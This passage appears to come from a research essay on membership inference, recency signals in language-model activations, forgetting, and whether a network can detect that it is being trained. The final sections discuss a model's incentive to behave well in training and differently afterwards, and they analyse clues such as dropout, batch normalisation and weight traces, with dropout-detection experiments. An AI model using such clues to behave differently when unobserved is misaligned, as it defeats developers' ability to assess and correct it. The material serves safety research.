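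Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to making that comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes its training data, its code and copies of the weights saved during training. AI2 first trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. A number called the seed fixes the order of the data, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat mid-training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, except for the 0.135% of tokens they replaced with documents of their own. AI2's original run served as the twin trained without those documents.

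The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and question-and-answer posts from StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so the included documents can't have been systematically newer, simpler or on different topics.

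The main results come from 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and were added to its training data once. To check that they were new, the researchers searched the data from both training stages for shared passages of 40 words or more.

They define a document's gain as

gain(d) = ℓ_new(d) − ℓ_twin(d),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token. To find the effect of inclusion, they subtracted the gain of the document left out from the gain of its included partner. The average difference was 0.0221 nats per token, and the included document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. A single exposure therefore does leave a trace.

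Detecting the trace in a single document is harder. The table shows how well the best-known scores detected it, using the same threshold for every document.

| Model available for comparison | AUROC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, using Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| The model as it was before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| A second AI2 run, same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
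| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Nobody outside such an experiment has the twin, but the second AI2 run worked nearly as well as the twin did. An outsider who could rebuild the training data exactly would therefore lose little by not knowing its order. The model from before mid-training, which anyone can download, was much less useful.

If members are rare, the test would be even less useful than the 3.8% figure suggests. Suppose someone screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The test would catch about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would be members.

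### Why 22 nats are not enough

A gain of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to about 22 nats over a 1,000-token document, so training on the document once makes the whole text about 4 billion times more probable. It seems strange that such a large change is so hard to detect.

Without a second model, this gain is hard to detect because documents' scores already differ by much more. The AUROC of 0.519 gives a rough idea of how much. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, that AUROC implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 nats per token, fifteen times the gain. The log-likelihood of a 1,000-token document would then typically be some 330 nats above or below average for reasons unrelated to membership, and the 22 nats gained from membership would be difficult to distinguish from that variation.

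The twin removes this problem, since a document that is hard for one model is hard for the other. But documents left out of training also became more probable, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 24 nats, give or take 29, so a text can easily become billions of times more probable without the model having trained on it. The ratio measures how much better one model predicts the text than the other does, and training on the text is only one possible reason for the difference.

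The single threshold also partly explains the low detection rate. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.767 would correspond to catching about 10% of members at 1% false positives, not 3.8%. The actual rate is lower because most of the highest-scoring non-members were arXiv papers, and the threshold had to be high enough to exclude them. With a separate threshold for each group of documents, the test caught 16.5% of members overall. It caught 52% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers because the posts' scores varied less. The average effect of inclusion was about the same in both groups (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token).

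Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise also raised the rate, from 3.8% to 8.8% with one threshold and from 16.5% to 31.4% with separate thresholds. Banaei and colleagues had not specified these refinements in advance and describe them as exploratory, so the exact figures need confirming on another model. Separate thresholds also require documents of the same kind that were definitely not in the training data.

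### Why papers outside the training data gained too

The arXiv papers randomly left out of the training data gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, nearly twice the effect of inclusion. Other arXiv papers, which were never candidates for inclusion, gained 0.0440. Wikipedia pages gained only about 0.011 and StackExchange posts 0.007.

The most likely reason is that the new run trained on more arXiv papers than the twin. Of the 67.3 million tokens the researchers inserted, 60.8 million came from arXiv. Papers share notation, stock phrases and subjects, so training on some makes others easier to predict. An included paper gained roughly 0.065 nats per token, about two thirds of which it would have gained from the other papers alone.

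Banaei and colleagues can't attribute the whole shift to the inserted text, because their hardware and some settings differed from AI2's, which might have caused part of it. The amount of inserted text also doesn't explain the order of the smaller groups. But on text neither had trained on, two AI2 runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, and the source that received by far the most new text shifted the most.

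An author can't easily tell from a model's predictions whether it trained on their novel. The model might predict the novel unusually well because it trained on it, or because it trained on many others in the same genre. Comparing the model with an older one can't separate these explanations unless some similar novels are known to have been left out of the training data.

### Repetition and pooling

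Some of the arXiv papers were inserted more than once. The effect was roughly proportional to the number of copies, rising from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. With the twin as reference and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These rates are rough, because most levels had only about 100 pairs and the threshold therefore depended on one or two high-scoring non-members. Even so, the test evidently began to catch most papers somewhere between four and eight copies.

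Combining evidence from several documents works even better. The average difference within a pair is 0.0221 and its standard deviation is 0.0309, a ratio of 0.715. Averaging over n pairs divides the standard deviation by √n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, one needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.715)² ≈ 12.1,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve for 5% and 80%. Thirteen pairs are enough, as repeated draws from the actual pairs confirmed. With the second AI2 run as reference, it takes 14 pairs, and with the model from before mid-training, 87.

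A publisher with a few dozen suitable documents might therefore have a good case, even though the evidence about each one would be weak. But the documents must be compared with others of the same kind. When Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because the mismatch would shift all their scores in the same direction.

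### What later training does to the trace

Copies of the weights saved during mid-training show that the model forgot a great deal over tens of billions of tokens, even though documents inserted early were about as detectable at the end as documents inserted late.

Mid-training took 23,852 updates, and Banaei and colleagues scored every document on copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates. A document's effect was zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and faded. The jump was largest early on, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily to zero. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at an average of 0.084 nats per token, and 21% of that remained at the end of training. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.022 but 82% remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018. Averaged over all documents,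 the effect fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 further updates, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

These percentages are upper limits, because the first copy of the model saved after a document came on average about 500 updates later, when some of the document's effect had already faded. Earlier documents produce larger jumps but have longer to be forgotten, and the balance between the two depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate had fallen on a different schedule, early and late documents would probably not be equally detectable.

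Developers then turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers, preferences between answers, and automatically scored tasks. Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and the twin through AI2's full recipe. The average effect afterwards was 0.0196 nats per token, 89% of its earlier size, but documents became harder to detect. The AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and a pair's effect before chat training correlated only weakly with its effect afterwards (0.32). For StackExchange posts, which had been the easiest to detect, the AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

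The trace also depends on the exact form of the text. In a smaller comparison, the model was trained on papers in LaTeX, the code they were written in, and then tested on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect was about a third as large, though with only 271 pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

Small edits can hide membership completely from simple tests. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* replaced a single token in each training document with a random one. A test based on the loss then flagged none of these documents, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. This makes sense, because a random token might easily add 10 nats to the total loss. In a text of 250 tokens, that is 0.04 nats per token, nearly twice the average effect of one exposure given above.

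### Thousands of reference models

A single twin trained without a document shows only how one run would have gone. The method in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* uses many reference models, some trained on the document and some not, and checks which group's scores the target model's score fits better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied this method on a much larger scale than anyone had before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, on random halves of collections of up to 100 million web texts.

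For models trained with one pass over a standard amount of data, the highest AUROC was 0.699, even with 128 reference models per test. That result came from a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model scored 0.553. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Repeated passes over the same data raised the AUROC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

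Many texts also had close to a 50% chance of being classified correctly, and their classification could change with the order of the training data. Texts seen late in training were easier to detect once training ended, unlike in the OLMo experiment. The two experiments used different models, data and training settings, so it isn't clear which of these explains the discrepancy.

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the test on one model had flagged most strongly. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. None could realistically be extracted from the model. Even for the easiest one, a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce a 50-token passage from the text's opening would take more than 230,000 attempts. Morris and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognition and recall.

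### A network judging alone

Every method that worked on single documents used other models trained on nearly the same data. The log-likelihood a network computes for a document is the sum of two unknowns: how predictable the document would have been without training on it, and how much that training added. A model trained on nearly the same data but without the document can be used to measure the first. A network judging the document by itself has only its own weights and no such model for comparison.

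The network can estimate the first, however, because its probabilities at each position determine the average log-probability to expect there. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the expected log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. If the likelier token comes next, the actual log-probability is −0.11, which is 0.22 higher than expected. Averaging this difference over a document gives a score that needs no other model. It was the best such score in the OLMo experiment, but its AUROC was only 0.566, and it identified 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

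Repetition should make it easier for a network to tell whether it trained on a document. If the spread between documents is about 0.33 nats per token, as estimated above, the plain loss would have an AUROC of roughly 0.63 after eight exposures and 0.94 after 32. A network could then recognise a much-copied text from the loss alone, but the effect of a single exposure would be too small to distinguish from the variation between documents.

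These results concern output probabilities, and the activations might contain more information. The storage bound rules out a complete list of web pages in a model of this size, but not a partial one.

#### Probes on activations

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to detect from a model's activations whether a text was in its training data. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which are hard to get when the training data is secret. So they collected a few hundred texts that the model couldn't have trained on, fine-tuned a copy of the model on half of them, and trained a linear probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves. They then applied the probe to the original model.

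On two test sets split by date, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, better than the other scores tested. The probe's training texts were divided at random, so it can't have learned to detect dates directly. It could still have learned a general sign of familiarity, which older texts on well-covered subjects would also trigger.

A fairer test used a model whose developers had deliberately added certain exam questions to its training data. The probe scored 0.540 on a set of questions added once and 0.519 on another set added twice. With about 800 questions in each group, 0.519 is within the range of chance. Liu and colleagues call detection at this level unsatisfactory.

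Banaei and colleagues didn't test activations, but their pairs would allow a much cleaner experiment, in which a probe is trained on some of the coin flips and tested on the others. If the probe scored clearly above 0.566, the network would contain usable information about membership that its output probabilities don't reveal.

#### Training the model to reproduce the text

Another approach is to change the model's weights. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give a copy of the model the beginning of each document and train it with rewards for continuations that resemble the real ending. The reward also counts resemblance to other documents' endings, so that the training doesn't simply teach the model the right answer. If the original training left a faint memory of a document, its ending should be easier to elicit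 than that of a document the model never saw.

The method beat the scores that are computed without changing the weights. On BookMIA, where the members are older books and the non-members were published in 2023 or later, its AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.633 for Min-K%. But Das and colleagues had reached 0.914 on BookMIA with a classifier that used only the words in the text. Yin and colleagues reached 0.924 on a test set of arXiv papers, where the non-members were again from later dates. On WikiMIA-2024 Hard, which reduces the difference in topics by comparing older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles, the AUROC was 0.606.

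Further training may well reveal traces that a forward pass doesn't, but these comparisons can't establish how much of the improvement comes from membership in the training data. Even if all of it did, the method needs many updates to a copy of the model, so it wouldn't show that the original model could recognise the document when a user pastes it in.

#### Asking the model

Outsiders can often see only the text a commercial chatbot produces. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the start of a document, collect several continuations, and measure how much of the real ending appears in them. On WikiMIA, this method had an AUROC of up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT.

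They also tried a method closer to asking the model directly, a multiple-choice quiz that presents the real passage alongside paraphrases. A model should pick the original more often if it trained on it. The quiz scored about 0.55 on the same texts. Since WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date, even that small success may have nothing to do with membership. A model that has seen neither version might also pick the original because paraphrases can be awkwardly worded.

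A model asked whether a page was in its training data computes its reply from its weights and the text of the page, so the reply can't be more accurate than the best test that uses only those two things. A "yes" about *Pride and Prejudice* would almost certainly be right, but anyone could guess that without consulting the model.

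## How recently something was learned

When a model trains on a document, the trace in its weights strengthens sharply and then fades, as Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2. A network might use how far the trace has faded to tell old knowledge from new. But a weak trace could come from one recent exposure or many old ones, so its strength alone doesn't show when something was learned. Testing whether activations contain better information about timing requires a model with a known training order.

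### Six sets of names in sequence

Krasheninnikov and colleagues made such a model from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as where they lived and when they died, and replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf" so that the model couldn't rely on earlier training about those people. They split the people into six sets of about 2,600, according to Krasheninnikov's slides, and fine-tuned the model on one set after another, with five passes through each. The sets contained the same kinds of facts and were used for the same amount of training, so they differed only in when the model was trained on them.

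Afterwards, they asked questions in a form that the fine-tuning hadn't used, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. They averaged these over all the aliases in each set to get the set's centroid, and measured how far each centroid lay along a single direction, the average difference between the centroids of the first and last sets. The six centroids formed a nearly straight line, in the order the sets were trained on.

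This choice of direction puts the first and last sets at opposite ends, so only the order of the four sets between them is informative. A random order of those four would be right one time in 24, and the order was right in all four fine-tuning runs that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared, each with different aliases. The direction from the fifth centroid to the sixth also put all the sets in order, even though it was computed without the first four. The lines from separate runs were roughly parallel, so the direction probably existed in the model before the fine-tuning.

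Although the sets' averages lined up, their individual aliases overlapped a lot. A linear probe separated them better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it on 80% of the aliases from the first and last sets, and it classified over 90% of the remaining aliases correctly. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, especially older ones, so the probe did worse at distinguishing the first set from the second than the fifth from the sixth.

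| Model and data | Probe accuracy, early against late aliases |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, random-letter aliases | over 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and more varied sentences | about 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights | about 85% |
| All six sets mixed together from the start | 50% |
| No fine-tuning | 50% |
| Labels shuffled before training the probe | 50% |

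The last three rows are controls, and guessing would score 50%. If the early and late aliases had differed in spelling, for example, the probe would also have worked on the model without fine-tuning. The effect doesn't depend on repetition either. The probe did as well after a single pass through each set, with five times as many examples, as it had after five passes through the original examples.

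### Confidence as a rival explanation

A model may be more confident about what it learned last, in which case the probe could be detecting confidence. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed 13 statistics for each example, including the size of the activations and the entropy of the output. They sorted the examples into bins by these statistics, handling activations and outputs separately, and discarded examples until each bin had equal numbers of early and late aliases. A probe trained on the remaining examples can't use those statistics to tell early aliases from late ones. For most of the last ten token positions, this probe did about as well as one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

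They also had the model write 20 continuations from each position, and balanced the sets for how varied and uncertain the continuations were. The probe then scored several percentage points lower at most positions, but still well above chance.

*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* proposes a more specific version of the confidence explanation. It reports that activations in the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B linearly encode, fairly well, the logit that the model had just given to the token that actually came next. If the model predicts recently learned material better, a recency probe might be detecting this logit. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the sets by the likelihoods of earlier tokens, which made almost no difference at most positions, so the simplest form of this explanation is probably wrong. A subtler form could still be right, because balancing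 controls only for the statistics the researchers measured.

### Why "recency" is only approximate

The direction does not measure the time since the model first encountered an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this by training the model again on one of the earlier sets, as a seventh stage. That set's centroid moved to the recent end of the line. Sometimes the sets that had originally followed it moved with it, and their order reversed.

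The amount of training also affects a set's position on the line. When one set got 15 passes instead of five, its centroid moved further towards the recent end. The order of the sets didn't change, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a big enough difference in training would change it. A set could therefore be near the recent end because the model trained on it recently or because it got more passes.

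After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the model had trained on every set equally recently, but the centroids kept their original order while moving closer together. This is the hardest result to explain by recency. Accuracy at telling the first set from the last fell from over 90% to about 63% with random-letter aliases, and from about 80% to about 60% with the more natural ones.

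Another possibility is that the direction tracks the average time of all exposures. At the end of the six stages, the average exposures to the first and last sets are 25 passes apart, counting each pass through one set as a unit of time. After n mixed passes, the gap is

5 × 25 / (5 + n),

or 12.5 after five mixed passes and 3.6 after 30. The gap keeps shrinking, but the probe's accuracy was mostly flat after the first few mixed passes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the old order survives because nothing in the training gives the model a reason to remove it. In that case the direction partly records the route that the weights took, which can't be reduced to a single date.

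The signal also seems to be tied to the person more than to the particular text. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe correctly identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it couldn't distinguish the stages at all. A model could therefore contain decent evidence that it learned about someone recently, but almost none about when it trained on a particular sentence about them.

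### Old, new and never seen

To see how the line develops, Krasheninnikov and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each training stage and included the sets it hadn't trained on yet. Those sets were at one end of the line, the latest set was at the other, and older ones were in between. The direction that best separates seen from unseen sets also put the seen sets in order of training. The known-entity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 may therefore be a coarse measure of the same thing, although the two experiments used different models. Both could also reflect some form of confidence, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

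By the fourth stage, the first set had drifted back among the unseen ones on the original axis but remained clearly separate from them in the other direction. The model therefore seemed to have forgotten the first set only when its activations were read along the original axis.

A model can also learn to report this signal in words. After fine-tuning a model on two sets in sequence, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it further to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's later layers can therefore use the information, just as an outside probe can. But the model needed thousands of labelled examples to learn this. In ordinary operation, the signal might be an indirect clue to whether training is under way, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use it.

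### Forgetting as a fading signal

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by the success rate of a membership test or similar attack. A training procedure forgets an example after k updates if the attack's success rate is at or below a chosen threshold k updates after the example was last used. If the threshold is set at chance, forgetting means that the test does no better than guessing whether the model trained on the example.

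One of their measures uses canaries, which are made-up secrets planted in the training data. Its value, called the exposure, is

log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one),

where the secret with the lowest loss has rank 1. If there are 1,024 possible secrets and the true one ranks first, the exposure is 10 bits. In a speech-recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when training on them stopped. It fell to 5.6 over the next 10,000 updates, which made the secrets about 330 times harder to guess, and to about 2 after another 40,000.

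Repetition slowed forgetting a great deal. For an image classifier, the membership test was more precise 20,000 updates after training on an image ten times than 200 updates after training on one once. An example repeated long ago can therefore leave a stronger trace than a recent example that appeared only once.

The learning rate also affects how quickly a model forgets. Jagielski and colleagues cut it to a tenth partway through training, and the model forgot examples from just before the cut more slowly than those from just after it. The model had learned the earlier examples through large updates, and the small updates that followed did little to overwrite them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) kept the rate constant in a small fine-tuning experiment, and moving the same canary from early to late in training still raised its median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29. Krasheninnikov and colleagues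 also kept the rate constant, so a falling rate can't explain the line they found.

An example that a network has forgotten in this sense can still affect its weights. Jagielski and colleagues considered someone who knows the entire training set and its order, and can replay the training with and without the example. Even 95 passes through the data later, this person could tell with 97% accuracy whether a small classifier of clothing images had been trained on the example. Someone without that knowledge became steadily less accurate. A network can't replay its own training, so it can forget an example that an outsider with full records could still detect.

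### Loss that falls before a document returns

Loss on a document normally rises steadily while a model trains on other things. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found an exception they call anticipatory recovery. They fine-tuned Pythia models on news articles in a fixed cycle, making several updates on each article before moving to the next. Their first experiment trained a model with a billion weights on 100 articles for five rounds, with ten updates per article in each round.

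In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the model trained on the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The model never had two articles in the same context, so it couldn't learn their order from the text. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other articles in each round, the loss on the first one rose until the model trained on it again.

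They measure the strength of the effect with a recovery score,

(highest loss − loss just before the next turn) / (highest loss − loss just after the last turn).

If the loss is 1 after training on an article, rises to 3 and falls to 2 before the article comes up again, the score is 0.5. Among models with up to 2.8 billion weights, scores rose sharply between 160 million and 410 million. The effect also appeared in some image models and, more weakly, in models that started from random weights. Cycles of 10 to 200 articles all produced it. Longer passages and fewer updates per article weakened it, presumably because the model learned each article less thoroughly.

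The loss on an article just before its turn depends only on the current weights and the article, so it would be just as low if the researchers stopped training at that point. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model expects the article. Training on the 21st article also helps with the 20th almost as much as training on the 20th helps with the 21st, whereas a forecast would help only with what comes next.

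Yang and colleagues reproduce the effect in a toy model with no text at all. Each document i is a fixed list of numbers x_i, which a slowly changing matrix P turns into a point P x_i. A second set of weights, w, changes quickly. In the simplest version, the loss is

½ ‖P x_i − w‖².

Each training step first moves the document's point slightly towards w, then sets w equal to that point. Since w starts the step at the previous document's point, each document's point moves towards the one before it. If the points for two successive documents are at 0 and 10 and the step covers a tenth of the distance, the second point moves to 9 and w is then set to 9.

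Over many rounds, the points settle into a loop in the order of the cycle. As w moves around the loop, it approaches the first document's point before that document's turn, and the loss falls. The real models behave similarly. When Yang and colleagues reduced the last layer's weights to their three main directions of change, the weights traced a helix with one turn per round. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

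Anticipatory recovery also makes loss an unreliable measure of how recently a model trained on something. In the 100-article cycle, the model's loss on an article was lower when 95 articles had passed since it last trained on it than when 60 had.

### From small experiments to pretraining

The fine-tuning experiments differ greatly from pretraining. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, each alias appeared in 20 training examples within about 400 consecutive updates, then did not appear again. Yang and colleagues updated the model up to 20 times on a single article. In pretraining, most documents appear once or a few times. Each update in the OLMo 2 experiment covered about two million tokens, or some 2,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, so no single document determined the update's direction.

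Models retain some trace of the order in which they saw their pretraining data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove that one model derives from another by checking whether the suspect model gives higher likelihoods to text from later in the original model's training. Of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, all but six showed a correlation between likelihood and training order that would occur by chance at most once in 100 million times. A Pythia model trained in a different order showed almost no correlation.

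A correlation that certain can still be tiny. With 100,000 texts, a rank correlation of about 0.018 would be enough to reach that certainty, and the later of two random texts would then have the higher likelihood only about 50.6% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the likelihoods of individual texts as noisy. Their result shows that the weights contain information about training order, but it doesn't suggest that a model could tell when it was trained on a single page.

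In most experiments that insert material into pretraining, models remember the material more strongly when they saw it recently. *Hubble* (2025) reports that memory of passages inserted 256 times peaked after the last copy was inserted, then decayed, and that models given the passages only early in training remembered them less well at the end than models given them late. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers replaced whole batches at nine points in a training run. The loss on each batch changed sharply just after the model trained on it, then moved back towards the loss of a model that had never seen the batch.

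However, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that a large share of what Pythia models can recite word for word dates from very early in pretraining, before the models have learned even basic general patterns. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that repetition and recency don't fully determine what a model memorises. It suggests that the model's spare capacity, how well it had learned the language by then, and the other data using that capacity also matter.

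Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the direction they found would also order pretraining data by when it was learned. This is hard to test because pretraining data is shuffled. If a name occurs n times at random points in a training run, its last occurrence is on average 1/(n + 1) of the run before the end. That is a tenth of the run for a name with nine mentions and a thousandth for one with 999. Frequent names are therefore nearly always recent, so a probe for recency could succeed by detecting frequency. A fair test would compare names that occur equally often but were last mentioned at very different times.

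## Whether a network can tell that it is being trained

A model that learned something a moment ago is probably still in training, so the recency direction in Llama's activations could be an indirect clue that training is under way. Direct evidence is much harder to get, because the backward pass and the weight update come after the network computes its answer.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe why a model might behave differently if it could tell that it was being trained. Suppose training rewards a different answer from the one the model would otherwise give. Giving the unrewarded answer during training leads to an update against it, but giving it in ordinary use does not. A model that could distinguish the two situations might therefore behave well in training and differently afterwards, and developers would learn little from its good behaviour in training.

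### Why a forward pass cannot settle the question

The argument against direct knowledge has three premises:

1. A forward pass depends only on the input x, the weights θ and the running mode m, which includes any random noise.
2. The backward pass and the update begin only after the forward pass has finished.
3. Whether they begin can depend on events outside x, θ and m. The training program might crash, for example, or a researcher might want only the log-likelihood.

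Two passes with the same x, θ and m therefore produce exactly the same activations, even if an update follows only one of them. Any output about whether the network is being trained is also the same in both passes, so it must be wrong in one of them.

For example, suppose the toy network's two weights are 3 and 2. It receives 2, computes 6 and outputs 12, and an update then changes the weights to 2.84 and 1.76. If the power fails just after the network outputs 12, the weights stay the same. The network computes the same 6 and 12 whether or not the update happens.

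Training can't simply use a special forward pass that the network could recognise, because the backward pass needs the activations from the computation it is meant to improve. In the toy network, the loss would grow by 24 per unit increase in the second weight. That is the activation, 6, times the rate at which the loss grows with the output, 4. If training computed something unrelated to what the network computes in use, the updates would improve the wrong computation.

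Recognising the input doesn't help either, because the recognition comes from θ, which is the same whether or not another update follows.

Although the argument rules out certainty, a network might still be able to make a good guess about whether it is being trained. Training and use normally differ in their inputs, weights or running modes, and a network could learn or infer which of these differences go with training.

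### What a clue is worth

Suppose a clue appears in 90% of training passes and 1% of all others, and 1% of the network's passes belong to training. Out of 100,000 passes, 1,000 are training passes, and 900 of those contain the clue. So do 990 of the other 99,000. By Bayes' rule,

P(training | clue) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

A clue that is 90 times as common in training as outside it therefore leaves the probability that the pass belongs to training slightly below 50%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise that probability to about 99%.

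When the clue is missing, the probability of training falls to 0.1%. This may be the more important number for the incentive that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, because a model that behaved well whenever training was reasonably likely would behave differently only if it had strong evidence that it was *not* in training.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%. With a starting probability of 50%, the same clue would give 99%. A network has no way to count its own passes, and the share that happen in training can vary widely. A popular chatbot may run far more passes for its users than it did in training, while a research model may hardly run outside training.

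### Clues in the weights

A network halfway through learning a set of facts might differ measurably from the same network before or after learning them. For example, the biases might shift early in fine-tuning, with more detailed changes coming later. If the network's activations reflected this half-finished state, it would have some evidence that training was under way.

Fine-tuning can leave visible marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) finds them by comparing activations from before and after fine-tuning. A network doing a forward pass has only its current weights, so it can't make that comparison. The marks also remain after training stops. Users get the weights produced by the last update, and those weights have the same marks when the first user runs the network as they would have had in another training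 step.

In pretraining, each document has only a small effect on the weights because every update combines many documents. A repeated document would normally come up after many other updates, when much of its effect had faded. Suppose the remaining clue appeared in 51% of training passes and 50% of other passes. Finding it would raise a 1% probability of being in training to 1.02%.

This objection is weaker for fine-tuning on a small set of documents repeated many times in quick succession. A clue in the weights should therefore be easier to find there than in training that mixes everything together, and researchers could test this prediction.

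Detecting that the weights are *changing* is harder still, because it requires a comparison between two times. Only the weights and any saved text carry over from one forward pass to a later one. An agent that keeps notes could answer the same question every day and notice that its answers had shifted, but they would also shift if the developer had replaced it with a newer version.

Training doesn't directly reward a network for telling training from ordinary use, even though this ability could help it work out what training rewards. The updates come from a loss computed only on training passes, so the network's behaviour in ordinary use never affects them. If a model has the ability, it is more likely a by-product of something else, such as training text about how companies train language models.

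### How dropout and batch normalisation change the pass

The running mode can provide a much cleaner clue. With dropout at rate p, each activation a becomes 0 with probability p and a/(1 − p) otherwise. Its average is still a, because (1 − p) × a/(1 − p) = a, but it now varies randomly with a standard deviation of

a √(p / (1 − p)),

which is a third of a when p is 0.1.

It is easy to design a network that detects when it is being trained with dropout. Suppose two units always compute the same nonzero number, and a later unit computes the size of the difference between them. Without dropout, the difference is always 0. With a dropout rate of 0.1, exactly one of the two units drops out 18% of the time, which makes the difference positive. If the network has 20 such pairs, at least one pair will differ 98% of the time, and there are no false alarms.

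Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, also works differently in training. It subtracts an average from each activation and divides the result by a standard deviation. In training it calculates both numbers from the current batch of inputs, while in use it takes them from running averages stored during training. For example, an activation of 6 becomes 1 in a training batch with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, but it becomes 0.5 in use if the stored average is 5 and the standard deviation is the same.

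This is easier to detect in smaller batches. If a training batch contains only two inputs, any unequal activations at a given unit become +1 and −1, which would be an obvious sign of training. In a batch of several hundred, the average and standard deviation are usually close to the stored ones, so there is little to detect. Language models mostly use a kind of normalisation that works on one internal state at a time, in the same way in training and in use, so it provides no sign of training.

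### Whether language models notice dropout

Fornasiere and colleagues, at the research organisation LawZero, tested whether eight language models with 8 to 36 billion weights could detect dropout. According to their documentation, none of the models had trained with dropout. In each experiment, the researchers disturbed the model's activations while it processed one sentence of the prompt. They either applied dropout or added Gaussian noise, a random number from a bell curve, to each activation. They then asked the model a question with two possible answers and took the most probable next token as its reply.

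#### Locating the disturbance

In the easiest task, the researchers gave the model two sentences and asked which one they had disturbed. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. Most models reached 90% even with sentences of three tokens.

Disturbing a sentence might make a model more likely to choose it, whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked the models an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a wide range of disturbance strengths, the models got more than 95% of these questions right, whereas always choosing the disturbed sentence would have given 50%.

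The models also weren't just picking the less probable sentence, because for most of them, disturbing the second sentence made it more probable. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that the models track how far the activations are from what is normal at that layer and position. That would make the ability a kind of out-of-distribution detection, applied to activations instead of inputs.

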